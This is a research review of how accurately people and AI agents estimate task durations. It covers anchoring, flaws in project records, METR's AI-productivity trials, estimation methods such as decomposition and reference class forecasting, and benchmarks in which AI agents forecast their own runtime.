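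Inconsistency limits how accurate an estimator can be. If one estimate of a task is 71% higher than another, the two miss the true effort by a typical factor of at least 1.31 (the square root of 1.71), whatever that effort is. Inconsistency also makes learning harder, because a developer who compares one estimate with the outcome can't easily tell a lasting bias from that day's chance error.

Part of the variation comes from numbers that should not affect estimates, an effect called anchoring. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Aranda and Easterbrook, participants estimated the same software project after reading a guess of either 2 months or 20 months from someone who admitted having no estimating experience. Those who read the higher guess gave estimates more than twice as long. In another experiment, described by Jørgensen, an early estimate based on very little information strongly biased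 people's later estimates, even though the experimenters had told them not to use it.

The effect is probably weaker when companies estimate real work. *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates* (Aranda, 2011) discusses a field experiment in which Jørgensen and Grimstad paid 46 outsourcing companies from various countries to estimate the same five projects. Some companies received the original specification, and others received a version altered to say, for example, that the client expected an unrealistically low cost. The alterations changed the estimates much less than similar alterations had in laboratories. The laboratory results show that anchoring exists, but they are a poor guide to how much of a real overrun it causes.

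### What project records leave out

Even accurate project records can be misleading, because people act on their estimates. A team that has promised to finish in 100 hours may skip improvements it would otherwise have made. Jørgensen cites a simulation study in which an over-optimistic estimate, combined with a strong emphasis on accuracy, led managers to act in ways that made the estimate more realistic. When actual times are close to the estimates, this may therefore reflect skill at working to a target more than skill at forecasting.

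Teams can also meet an estimate by delivering less. Suppose a team estimates 100 hours, drops features that account for a fifth of the work and finishes in 100 hours. The record shows no overrun, but at the same pace the full job would have taken 125 hours. Moløkken and Jørgensen found little reliable evidence on how often this happens. Standish claimed that only 7.3% of projects delivered everything in the original specification. In another survey, managers said that 72% of users were satisfied or very satisfied with what they got, but none of the surveys asked the users themselves.

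Cancelled projects usually have no final cost to compare with the estimate. Project Smart's *Chaos Report* (2014), a copy of the 1994 report, gives cancellation rates of 29.5% for large companies, 37.1% for medium ones and 21.6% for small ones. It also reports 94 restarts for every 100 projects, and a restarted project may get a new estimate. These figures deserve the same caution as Standish's overrun figures. But if companies tend to cancel the projects that are furthest over budget, the remaining records will make estimates look more accurate than they were.

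Competitive bidding has the opposite effect, as with the house painters in Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's example, and this effect could be large enough to explain the whole average overrun. Suppose five companies bid their honest estimates for a project. The estimates are right on average on a log scale, their errors are independent, and about two-thirds of them fall between 22% below and 28% above the true cost. If the customer always takes the lowest bid, the typical winner will overrun by about 34%. Real customers also consider quality, and many projects have no bidding, so this does not show that selection causes most overruns.

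*Software effort estimation terminology* (Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold, 2005) argues that vague use of the word "estimate" makes records of accuracy hard to interpret. A bid should be low enough to win the contract, a plan should encourage efficient work, and a forecast should give the most likely effort, yet Jørgensen reports that companies often use one number for all three. Jørgensen and Boehm, in *Software Development Effort Estimation*, note that projects also differ in what they count as actual effort. Some count only programming and others the full development cycle, and not all include training and overtime.

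### METR's trial of experienced developers

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by collecting forecasts before anyone knows how the work will be done. METR ran one in early 2025 to find out whether AI tools save developers time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes how 16 developers completed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in open-source projects where they had worked for an average of five years. For each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI tools and without them. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

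| | Change in completion time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' belief after the study | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

The developers expected AI to save them time and afterwards believed it had, but it slowed them down. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but even the lower end is far from what they believed. Developers reported their own working times, which could have introduced an error, so Becker and colleagues checked the reports against screen recordings. For the same tasks, they found a slowdown of 25% using the recordings and 24% using the reported times.

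The forecasts still helped predict which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of 0.64 with actual times when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it was not. The raw averages showed a slowdown of 34% with AI, but the tasks randomly assigned to AI happened to be ones that developers had expected to take longer. Adjusting for the forecasts reduced the estimated slowdown to 19%. A person can therefore rank tasks fairly well by length and still be wrong about whether a new tool makes them longer or shorter. Developers were still wrong about this after doing the work, perhaps because they did each task only once, either with or without AI, and never saw how long the alternative would have taken.

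The 19% slowdown no longer applies to current tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second METR experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first study (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and 4% less time for the 47 new developers (−15% to +9%).

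METR (2026) considers even these results unreliable and thinks the true saving is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Measuring time also became harder because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

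In its newest measurement, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave all participants the same task so that differences in task choice would not affect the result. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compares two AI models, so it does not measure the time saved compared with working without AI.

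People still believe AI saves much more time than anyone has measured. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group for how much AI had increased the value of their work. METR suspects that its staff had the first trial in mind and adjusted for it, though they may have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well.

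## Trials of methods for improving human estimates

Researchers have tested many ways to make people's estimates more accurate. Some only make the estimates longer, which improves accuracy if they were too short and reduces it otherwise. Trials that record how long the work took are therefore more informative than trials that only compare estimates.

### Listing the parts of a task

People who think of a task as a whole may forget some of its steps. To unpack a task, the forecaster lists its parts, or reads a list of them, and then makes one estimate for the whole task. In 2004, Kruger and Evans asked people how many days their Christmas shopping would take, but had some of them first list everyone they were buying for. The people who made lists forecast more days. According to *Improving Time Estimation in Witness Memory*, thinking through the parts also reduced bias in estimates for preparing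 food and getting ready for a date. Unpacking helps less when a task has few parts.

Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas found in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* that the effect depends on which parts the list names. They asked 152 students how long it would take to format a plain dictionary entry to match a printed one. Students whose instructions mentioned italics and bold, which are quick to add, gave shorter estimates than students whose instructions named no parts. Students whose instructions mentioned phonetic characters, which are slow to insert, gave the longest estimates, though not significantly longer than those given no parts. In another experiment, students imagined preparing for a date after a run. They forecast more time if the question mentioned taking off their running clothes than if it mentioned putting on the clothes for the date. Hadjichristidis and colleagues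 suggest that people imagine the steps after the named one in more detail than the steps before it. Naming parts that people would have thought of anyway had no effect. The students never did the tasks, so the experiments don't show which estimates were more accurate.

In other trials, unpacking had a limited effect or none. Carney (2023) reports that it lengthened estimates only when the uncertainty came from chance rather than gaps in knowledge. Huang (2021) had online workers unpack a to-do list and found no reduction in the planning fallacy.

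Planning in detail can make estimates worse. *Planning Fallacy*, an essay on this research, describes an experiment on Christmas shopping in which people without special instructions expected to finish four days before Christmas. People who first planned their shopping in detail were more optimistic, but both groups finished about three days before. Planning in reverse may avoid this problem. In the four experiments of *Backward planning*, people who planned backwards, from the last step to the first, predicted later finishing times than people who planned forwards. Only the fourth experiment recorded when people actually finished, and in it the backward planners' predictions were less biased.

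Software companies use checklists to improve their estimates. Furulund and Moløkken-Østvold (2007) found that estimates were 10% too low on average in projects with a checklist and 38% too low in projects without one. These were ordinary company projects, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### Estimating each part separately

Decomposition goes further than unpacking because the forecaster estimates every part and adds up the results. Forsyth and Burt (2008) tested it with small office jobs such as delivering letters and proofreading. In one experiment, estimates for whole sets of tasks were 2% and 5% too high, and the sums of separate estimates were 9% and 10% too high. In another, estimates for the whole were 13% and 26% too low, while the sums were exactly right in one case and 8% too low in the other. Decomposition raised the estimates in both experiments, but made them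 more accurate only in the one where they had been too low.

Compression can explain why the total rises. In the earlier model, a forecaster with a compression exponent of 0.5 typically forecasts 26 minutes for a 45-minute task. If this forecaster splits the task into three 15-minute parts, each forecast is right and the total is 45 minutes. If the forecaster splits it into nine 5-minute parts, each forecast is 8.7 minutes and the total is 78, three times the original forecast, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about the work.

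Two other errors make the total too low. The first is leaving out a part, which may be why Moløkken found that software professionals who added up estimates for the parts were more optimistic than those who estimated whole projects. The second is adding up the most likely times instead of the average times. Suppose each of ten parts takes 10 minutes four times out of five, but 60 minutes the fifth time. The most likely times add up to 100 minutes, but each part takes 20 minutes on average, so the whole task takes 200 minutes on average.

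Connolly and Dean (1997), in *Decomposed versus holistic estimates of effort required for software writing tasks*, asked advanced programming students to estimate both whole projects and their subtasks. Later reviews cite the study both for and against using decomposition to improve the best guess, but its results for ranges are clearer. Almost half of the outcomes fell outside the students' ranges, though the students had given only a 1% chance to an outcome above the range and 1% to one below it. Neither decomposition nor training in estimation made the ranges more realistic, but a procedure that encouraged students to set generous upper and lower limits did.

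### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting tries to correct the neglect of past cases by starting from them. The forecaster chooses a set of similar finished projects, works out the distribution of their results, and decides where the new project belongs in it. Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher who studies large projects, turned Kahneman and Tversky's idea into a procedure for transport planning, and the UK Department for Transport published it as guidance in 2004.

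Consultants first used the procedure that year on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The planners had forecast a cost of £320 million, which included £256 million for the expected work and a 25% reserve of £64 million. Past projects suggested that the line would need a 40% reserve, for a budget of £357 million, to have an even chance of staying within budget, and a 57% reserve, for a budget of £400 million, to have an 80% chance. The consultants warned that even these budgets were probably too low, because the percentages applied to projects at a later stage of planning. The tram opened three years late and cost £628 million in 2004 prices.

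The reference class forecast was closer than the planners' forecast but still far too low. One project can't show whether the method works, since even a perfect 80% limit should be exceeded one time in five. *Backward planning* cites studies by Flyvbjerg and his colleagues as evidence that the method reduces overruns in large construction projects. Those studies use project records rather than randomised trials, and *Backward planning* cautions that forecasters can rarely find a class of comparable projects so easily.

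Controlled experiments have tested ways to improve individual forecasts. In the 1994 tutorial experiment, students who connected their past assignments to the new one were no longer biased, though their typical error stayed the same. In the three experiments reported in *Knowledge of Previous Tasks*, learning how long an earlier task had taken reduced people's errors only when the next task was the same. In *A project effort estimation study*, researchers planned seven software projects using the recorded results of seven earlier ones. Every approach they used had an average error between 14% and 19%.

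Choosing the reference class also takes judgment. Someone planning to write a psychology textbook could compare it with all books, all textbooks or only psychology textbooks. The narrowest class is the most similar but may contain only a few unusual cases. One large government organisation based its estimate for a software project on a similar project that had gone very well. The earlier team had been exceptionally skilled, the new one was more typical, and the new project ran far over budget and schedule.

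Jørgensen, Indahl and Sjøberg (2003) studied adjusting an estimate based on the closest past case towards the average of a broader class. Suppose a hiker's most similar past walk took five hours, but the hiker's usual speed implies three hours for the new one. Weighting the two equally gives a forecast of four hours. Equal weights are reasonable when the correlation between the closest case's time and the new one's is about 0.5, and the closest case should get more weight when the correlation is higher.

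### Intervals built from past errors

When software professionals give ranges with 90% confidence, the ranges usually contain far fewer than 90% of outcomes. One reason is that people don't seem to know what 90% confidence means in practice. When Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) asked separate groups for ranges with 50%, 75%, 90% and 99% confidence, all four groups gave ranges of about the same width.

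In *An Effort Prediction Interval Approach Based on the Empirical Distribution*, Jørgensen and Sjøberg (2003) replaced this judgment with a calculation. The estimator makes a single best guess as usual, then collects past projects whose estimates were about as uncertain as the new one. The estimator then sorts the errors in those past estimates and chooses a confidence level. For a 90% interval, the estimator takes the errors at the 5th and 95th percentiles and applies them to the new guess.

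As an example, suppose a developer has finished ten similar tasks and divides the actual time for each by the estimate. In order, the ratios are:

0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 2.6

Of the developer's ten ratios of actual to estimated time, the second lowest is 0.8 and the second highest is 1.8. If the developer estimates 20 hours for a new task, the limits are 0.8 × 20 = 16 hours and 1.8 × 20 = 36 hours. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it because this developer has usually guessed too low. The median ratio is 1.15, so a better single forecast would be 1.15 × 20 = 23 hours.

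It is tempting to call this an 80% interval, since it contains eight of the ten past ratios. But the ten ratios divide the number line into eleven gaps, and if the new task is like the old ones, its ratio is equally likely to fall in any of them. Seven of the gaps lie between the limits, so the chance is 7/11, or 64%. In general, the interval between the kth lowest and kth highest of n past ratios has a chance of

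(n + 1 − 2k)/(n + 1)

of containing the next one. Even the lowest and highest of ten ratios give only 82%, and a 90% interval needs at least 19 past tasks.

A developer with fewer records can assume that the ratios follow a particular curve. If their logarithms are normally distributed, and 0.8 and 1.8 are about the 20th and 80th percentiles, the 90% interval for the new task runs from about 11 to 53 hours. The extra width depends on the assumed curve, because ten tasks provide little evidence about rare, severe overruns.

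Jørgensen and Sjøberg used records of 145 software tasks to test intervals calculated from past estimation errors. The 90% intervals contained 85% of outcomes, and the 60% intervals contained 58%. The researchers then compared this method with the judgment of thirteen professionals, who estimated ten tasks that another organisation had completed and learned the actual effort after each one. On the last five tasks, the professionals' own 90% intervals contained 68% of outcomes, while intervals calculated from their earlier errors contained 82%. For a 20-hour estimate, the calculated intervals were typically 56 hours wide, compared with 26 hours for the professionals' own.

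Part of the gap between 82% and 90% is probably because each calculation used only five to nine earlier errors. The professionals also seem to have had some idea of which tasks were uncertain. When Jørgensen and Sjøberg lowered the confidence level until the calculated intervals also contained 68% of outcomes, those intervals were still wider than the professionals' intervals, at 34 hours for a 20-hour estimate. So the professionals' main mistake was to claim 90% confidence for intervals that contained only 68% of outcomes. The trial was small, and Jørgensen and Sjøberg did not test the differences for statistical significance because they had not chosen the tasks at random.

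A simpler remedy is to fix a range and ask how likely the actual time is to fall within it. For example, an estimator who expects a job to take 100 hours would say how likely it is to take between 50 and 200 hours. Jørgensen (2004) reports that this greatly reduces overconfidence when the range is wide. The method does not help when the range is narrow. Developers in another study gave at least a 60% chance that the actual time would be within 10% of their estimate, but that happened in only 15% of projects.

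### Logging time and getting feedback

Three studies found no evidence that programmers estimate more accurately after reviewing their past errors. Prechelt and Unger (2001) and Abrahamsson and Kautz independently studied the Personal Software Process, a training programme designed by Watts Humphrey in which programmers log their planned and actual times and analyse why the two differ. Neither study found that the programme made time estimates more accurate. Jørgensen and Gruschke (2009) had developers reflect after each task on what had gone well or badly with their estimates. These developers improved no more than others who did not take part in the sessions.

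These results seem to conflict with the experiments by Roy and colleagues, in which feedback about actual durations made forecasts more accurate. This is likely because software tasks differ more from one another than laboratory tasks do, so knowing how long one task took is less useful for estimating the next.

Feedback improves ranges, but slowly. Jørgensen and Teigen (2002) gave professionals 30 tasks that other developers had completed and told them the actual time after each estimate. Their 90% ranges contained the actual time for 64% of the first ten tasks, 70% of the next ten and 81% of the last ten.

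People seem to learn less from their own work than from someone else's. In an experiment by Gruschke and Jørgensen (2008), developers estimated and completed five tasks, and stated how likely their estimates were to be close to the actual times. They remained strongly overconfident. Other developers saw one person's estimates and actual times for the first three tasks, then judged how likely that person's next two estimates were to be close. Their probabilities were highly accurate. The people doing the work had the same record but apparently gave more weight to their plans. A log of estimates and actual times may therefore be most useful to another person, or as input to a calculation like Jørgensen and Sjøberg's.

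### Estimating in a group

Different people forget different steps and make different random errors, so a group can correct some of both. Averaging four estimates halves the typical size of their independent errors, but it leaves any bias that all four people share.

In planning poker, a method popular with software teams, each person privately picks a card with an estimate on it. Everyone shows their cards at once, so nobody can copy a senior colleague. Those with the highest and lowest estimates explain their reasons, and the team repeats the process until it agrees or reaches a set number of rounds. Moløkken-Østvold, Haugen and Benestad (2008) tested planning poker in a real software project and found that it reduced the median error from 50% to 33%.

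The numbers on the cards can cause errors. Many teams use numbers that grow further apart, such as 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and 20. Tamrakar and Jørgensen (2012) had students estimate a programming task in hours using either a scale of this kind or every whole number up to 40. The median estimate was 8 hours on the unevenly spaced scale and 20 on the evenly spaced one. Each is the middle number of its scale, which suggests that students who were unsure chose the middle. The effect was largest among inexperienced students.

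Group discussion improved estimates in a study of software professionals but worsened them in a study of students. Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen (2004) asked software professionals for estimates before, during and after a group discussion. The group estimates were higher and more realistic than the earlier individual ones, and more accurate than a simple combination of them, apparently because the groups thought of more of the activities involved. Buehler, Messervey and Griffin (2005) found that groups of students were more optimistic than individual students, perhaps because the groups talked mostly about how they would succeed.

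### Imagining failure in advance

Listing possible problems, or recalling past ones, before giving an estimate is meant to correct plans that assume success. The results are mixed. *Backward planning* cites one study in which people who thought about obstacles forecast longer times, and two in which instructions to consider problems or surprises had no effect. In another trial, people imagined scenarios that differed from their original plans but did not change their forecasts.

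Jørgensen (2010) found that software professionals who identified more risks could become more optimistic and more confident. This may be because risks get harder to think of as the list grows, and someone who struggles to think of another may conclude that the project is safe. Listing risks can still help a team prepare for them, even if it makes the forecast worse.

Asking first about an ideal case worked better. People's estimates of the most likely time tend to be close to their estimates for a case with no problems, so Jørgensen (2011) asked professionals how long a job would take under ideal conditions and then how long it would most likely take. This raised their estimates of the most likely time by 30%, which made them more realistic in that setting. As with decomposition, the same increase would make estimates less accurate if they were already high enough.

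### Asking how much work fits into a given time

Asking "How much can you finish by Friday?" usually produces more optimistic answers than asking "How long will this take?" Hayes-Roth (1980) gave people a list of errands and asked how many they could complete. Those with twelve errands and two hours chose a set that would have taken about five hours.

Halkjelsvik, Jørgensen and Teigen (2011) asked students how many pages of a book they could read in a given time. Students given five minutes said four pages, and students given 30 minutes said ten. The time was six times as long, but the answer was only two and a half times as large. Software professionals showed a similar pattern. Given 20 hours, they expected to finish 20% of a project, which implies a total of 100 hours. Given 100 hours, they expected to finish half of it, which implies a total of 200.

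The same compression that makes time forecasts for small jobs too long has the opposite effect here, making people promise too much work for a short period.

Asking people how much work they will finish in a set time works better when they have records of past work. Many software teams count the planned items they finished in recent weeks and expect to finish about as many the next week. These forecasts seem fairly accurate, but the improvement probably comes from using past counts rather than from the wording of the question.

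The unit of time can affect an estimate. Jørgensen (2016) asked 74 software professionals to estimate two tasks, with half of the participants answering in hours and half in workdays. For the smaller task, the average estimate was 45 hours in the first group and the equivalent of 88 hours in the second. Asking for an estimate in workdays may suggest that the task is large.

### Which causes the methods address

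| Cause of error | Methods | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing steps | Listing parts, separate estimates, backward planning, group discussion, imagining failure | Many experiments, with mixed results |
| Neglected history | Connecting past cases to the present one, reference class forecasting, logs | Some good experiments on small tasks, mostly project records for large ones |
| Motivation | Outside estimators, hidden cards, limits taken from past projects | Mainly practice |
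| False precision | Intervals from past errors, generous limits, asking for the probability of a wide range | Consistent but mostly small trials |

The trials give the strongest support to remedies for false precision. These methods widen ranges that are almost always too narrow, so they rarely do harm. Remedies for missing steps mostly lengthen the forecast, and a forecaster needs some record of past errors to know whether that will help. As a remedy for neglected history, measured times from very similar tasks have more experimental support than general reflection on the past.

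The remedies for motivation's effect on estimates are the weakest. Hidden cards stop people from copying one another, but they don't remove the reward for a low estimate, and the planning poker trial did not test their effect separately. The incentive can also affect the ranges people give. Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken-Østvold (2004) described two developers to software managers. One gave wide 90% ranges that contained 80% of outcomes, and the other gave narrow ones that contained 60%. Most preferred the developer with the narrow ranges and thought that developer knew more about the task.

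## Experiments in which agents forecast their own runtime

The remedies that helped people most relied on measured times from similar work. An AI agent usually lacks these measurements because it has no record of its earlier runs unless someone gives it one. Experiments by Garikaparthi and by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested how well models forecast their own runtime.

### Tasks that take seconds

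Garikaparthi asked four language models how many seconds each of 68 tasks would take them, then measured the time from sending the request to receiving the full response. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o and two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, which ran on a data-centre chip. The tasks included coding, debugging, summarising, reasoning and creative writing. The easiest coding task was a program that prints "hello world", and one of the hardest was an engine for matching text patterns. Each task was a single request and response without tools, so the models were not working as agents.

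| Model | Median forecast ÷ runtime | Mean forecast ÷ runtime | Correlation of forecast and runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 7.03 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 4.41 | 0.35 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | 1.48 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 2.66 | 0.18 |

Garikaparthi states in the abstract that forecasts overshoot by a factor of 4 to 7, but this range applies only to the two OpenAI models. The small models' forecasts were usually too short. Their mean ratios of forecast to actual runtime are above 1 only because a few forecasts were far too long.

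Whether these forecasts were too long or too short depends partly on the hardware. If OLMo3-7B had run on a chip twice as fast, the same forecasts would have had a median ratio of 1.10 instead of 0.55, and the model would have looked almost unbiased. The correlations are more informative about the models, because doubling the speed of every run would not change them. GPT-5 and GPT-4o had some idea of which tasks would take longer. The small models' correlations were too weak to distinguish from zero.

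OLMo3-7B's forecasts were 1.79 times the actual runtime for easy tasks but 0.39 times for very hard ones. People show a similar pattern in laboratory experiments. OLMo3-7B's forecasts probably show it because they don't depend on the runtime, which makes them too long for short tasks and too short for long ones.

Garikaparthi also varied how much GPT-5 reasoned before answering. The median ratio was 7.78 at the lowest setting and 3.78 at the highest. Garikaparthi attributes the improvement to the extra time spent reasoning, which brought the runtime closer to a forecast that was too long. If so, the lower ratio is not evidence that GPT-5 got better at predicting its speed.

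The results for Qwen3-8B are harder to explain this way. Turning on its optional reasoning mode made its output three to five times longer, and the median ratio fell from 0.78 to 0.59. The forecasts seem to have accounted for much of the extra time, though not all of it, whereas Garikaparthi concludes that they did not account for the model's reasoning. If the forecasts had stayed the same while the runs became three to five times longer, the ratio would have fallen to between 0.16 and 0.26, so the forecasts must have become roughly two to four times longer as well. They also became better at separating short tasks from long ones, with the correlation rising from 0.03 to 0.44 in this comparison.

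### Which of two tasks takes longer

A user deciding which job to start first only needs to know which will take longer. When Garikaparthi paired tasks at random, the models correctly identified the longer task in nearly all pairs. One task often took two to four times as long as the other, and simple rules, such as expecting code to take longer than a summary, usually gave the right answer.

Garikaparthi then picked 26 pairs on which such rules would fail. In 11 "counter-intuitive" pairs, the task labeled harder finished sooner. For example, a medium-difficulty task about a legal document took 9.2 seconds, while an easy task about an analogy took 19.7. The harder tasks in these pairs mostly required short, structured answers, while the easier ones encouraged long answers.

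GPT-5 identified the longer task in only 2 of the 11 pairs. GPT-4o was right on 6 and the small models on 5 each. A model guessing at random would get 2 or fewer right about 3% of the time, so Garikaparthi concludes that GPT-5 did worse than chance because it relied on how hard the tasks seemed.

Eleven pairs are too few to support strong conclusions. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's accuracy on such pairs runs from about 2% to 52%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. If all four models had guessed at random, there would still have been about a 12% chance that at least one of them scored as badly as GPT-5. In three of the pairs, the two runtimes also differed by less than 5%. In one of these, the task labeled as faster was slightly slower on average, because Garikaparthi ordered the tasks by which one was faster in most of six runs.

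Even with many more pairs, the test would show only that GPT-5 uses apparent difficulty as a clue. Any forecaster who uses that clue will do badly on pairs chosen to make it misleading. The results for random pairs suggest that the clue is usually reliable.

### Six tasks with tools

Garikaparthi also tested GPT-5 and GPT-4o as agents that could run commands, execute Python and edit files.

| Task | GPT-5 runtime (seconds) | Forecast ÷ runtime | GPT-4o runtime (seconds) | Forecast ÷ runtime |
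|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a landing page | 53 | 6.8 | 8 | 11 |
| Debug a project | 44 | 9.5 | 12 | 15 |
| Analyse data | 41 | 5.9 | 616 | 0.4 |
| Build a command-line tool | 75 | 8.0 | 615 | 0.8 |
| Refactor old code | 67 | 7.1 | 609 | 0.5 |
| Build a test suite | 57 | 26 | 611 | 2.0 |

GPT-5 completed all six tasks in 41 to 75 seconds. Its forecasts ranged from about 4 minutes for the data analysis to 25 minutes for the test suite, and their bias was about 9.

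GPT-4o's results are much less informative. Four of its runs ended just after ten minutes, within seven seconds of one another, which strongly suggests that a time limit stopped them. GPT-4o completed only two of the six tasks. Nobody knows how long the other four would have taken, so their ratios don't measure forecast accuracy. Garikaparthi summarizes the forecasts for these tasks as 5 to 10 times off, which fits five of GPT-5's six results and none of GPT-4o's.

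### The 222 tasks of AgentTime

AgentTime tests newer models on much more varied work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took its 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. The tasks include 52 exam questions, as well as software engineering, web research, desktop work, and research projects such as replicating a paper or training a small language model.

For each task, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked an agent in its usual harness, "How long will it take you to complete this task", and requested an answer in minutes. They then timed the same model and harness on the task in a new session, so that the agent could not adjust its work to match its forecast. All the agents ran at their highest reasoning setting.

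| | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | Fable 5.1 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were too high | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| Median forecast (minutes) | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Median runtime (minutes) | 6 | 10 | 13 |
| Bias | about 3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Typical factor | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Compression exponent (95% interval) | 0.89 (0.78–1.01) | 1.12 (0.97–1.29) | 0.89 (0.78–0.99) |

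All three agents usually overestimated how long their tasks would take, whereas the students underestimated the time they needed for theses and essays. The agents' forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9, so a forecast for a 10-minute task might be 29 minutes or 3.4 minutes. By comparison, average errors were typically 20–30% in the psychology studies that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen reviewed.

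All three agents had a median forecast of 15 minutes, although Fable 5.1 typically took about twice as long as Sol. If the forecasts had reflected each agent's own speed, Sol's median should have been much lower. The agents seem to share an estimate of how long such tasks take, regardless of which agent does the work.

The compression exponents are close to 1, so the forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the runtime. Sol therefore resembles forecaster B in the earlier example, whose forecasts were always double the actual time, and a user could improve Sol's forecasts by dividing them by 3. They would still be far from exact. If the errors follow a normal distribution on a log scale, removing the bias would lower Sol's typical factor from 3.8 to about 2.6. Removing the other two agents' biases would barely help them, and all three would end up with a typical factor between about 2.5 and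 3.

Some of the remaining error may be unavoidable, because runtimes vary from run to run. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran each task only once per agent in this condition, so they could not measure this variation. They also reached the models through subscriptions, direct access and a third-party provider, which may differ in speed.

Asking for forecasts in minutes may have raised them for short tasks. An agent that answers in whole minutes has to write either 0 or 1 for a question that takes 20 seconds, and 1 minute is three times the actual runtime. Fable 5.1 answered 0 twice and gave no number for six tasks. Astra forecast 80 hours for one task.

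GPT-5 overestimated its runtime by a factor of 6 and Fable 5.1 by a factor of only 1.3, but the difference may not reflect better forecasting. The two studies used different tasks, and newer agents at their highest reasoning setting may run for much longer than a single response from GPT-5. Longer runs can bring the runtime closer to a forecast that was too high, as they did across GPT-5's own reasoning settings.

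### An earlier study with almost constant forecasts

Before they finished AgentTime, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested forecasts on ProgramBench. In this benchmark, an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and must write a new program that behaves the same way. They prompted the agent to give its forecast in the first line of its output and then do the task.

| | Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | GPT-5.5 in Codex |
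|---|---|---|
| Average forecast (minutes) | 99 | 72 |
| Average runtime (minutes) | 85 | 17.5 |
| Range of runtimes (minutes) | 10–177 | 5–38 |
| Forecasts within a factor of 1.5 | 64% | 1% |
| Compression exponent | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Opus 4.8 usually forecast about an hour and a half, which happened to be close to its average runtime. GPT-5.5 also gave much the same forecast for every program, but its runs were far shorter. On tasks that Opus 4.8 finished in under 25 minutes, its forecasts were too high by about the same factor as GPT-5.5's. Opus 4.8's longest run took nearly 18 times as long as its shortest, but its fitted forecast is proportional to runtime raised to the power 0.24, so it only doubles over that range.

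These agents resemble forecaster A, who gave the same answer for every task, while the agents in AgentTime look more like forecaster B. The two studies differ in at least three ways that could explain the contrast: the models, the range of tasks, and how the researchers collected the forecasts.

Newer models may be better at telling long tasks from short ones. In a follow-up on the same ProgramBench tasks, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested Opus 5 and Sol, with the forecast and the work in separate sessions. Both agents still tended to overestimate their runtime, and letting them read the documentation or try the program first did not consistently help. Sol usually stopped after about thirty minutes, almost regardless of the program, while Opus 5 ran for a median of 93 minutes. When an agent's runtime depends so little on the task, much of the remaining variation may be chance, which no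 forecast can capture. Sol's nearly constant runtime would therefore lower its exponent even if it understood the tasks well.

Making the forecast in the same session as the task could have changed how long the agents worked, but this is unlikely to explain the low exponents. An agent that has just written "90 minutes" might try to fill the time, which should make its forecast look more accurate. Yet GPT-5.5 stopped, on average, after less than a quarter of the time it had forecast. Nobody has tested the same model with forecasts made both in the same session and in a separate one.

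The range of tasks is probably the most important difference. An agent might forecast 1 minute for every exam question and 90 minutes for every program, when three questions actually take 0.5, 1 and 2 minutes and three programs take 30, 90 and 270 minutes. Within each group the compression exponent is 0, because the forecast never changes. Across all six tasks it is 0.90, about the same as Sol's and Fable 5.1's in AgentTime.

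An agent could therefore get AgentTime's high exponents just by recognising that exam questions are quick and research projects are slow. To find out whether agents can also tell a long programming job from a short one, researchers would need to calculate the exponent within each kind of work. AgentTime has 14 ProgramBench tasks and only two or three from some other benchmarks, so the resulting exponents would be imprecise.

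Another early result comes from Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, who divided tasks into four groups by how long Fable 5 and Sol had actually taken and found that forecasts were closer to the runtime for longer tasks. This pattern may also partly reflect the grouping, because sorting by actual time can create such a pattern through regression to the mean, as in the records of human projects.

### Whose time the forecast describes

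Models learn how long tasks take largely from text about people, so an agent asked to forecast its own runtime might instead estimate how long a person would take. To test this, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5 and Sol how long tasks would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". They used 4,100 new sessions, in which the models saw only text.

Fable 5 estimated that a skilled human would take about four times longer than it would, and Sol estimated about three times longer. Replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" changed the estimates by only 3%. Both models also expected to be slightly faster than other frontier AI agents.

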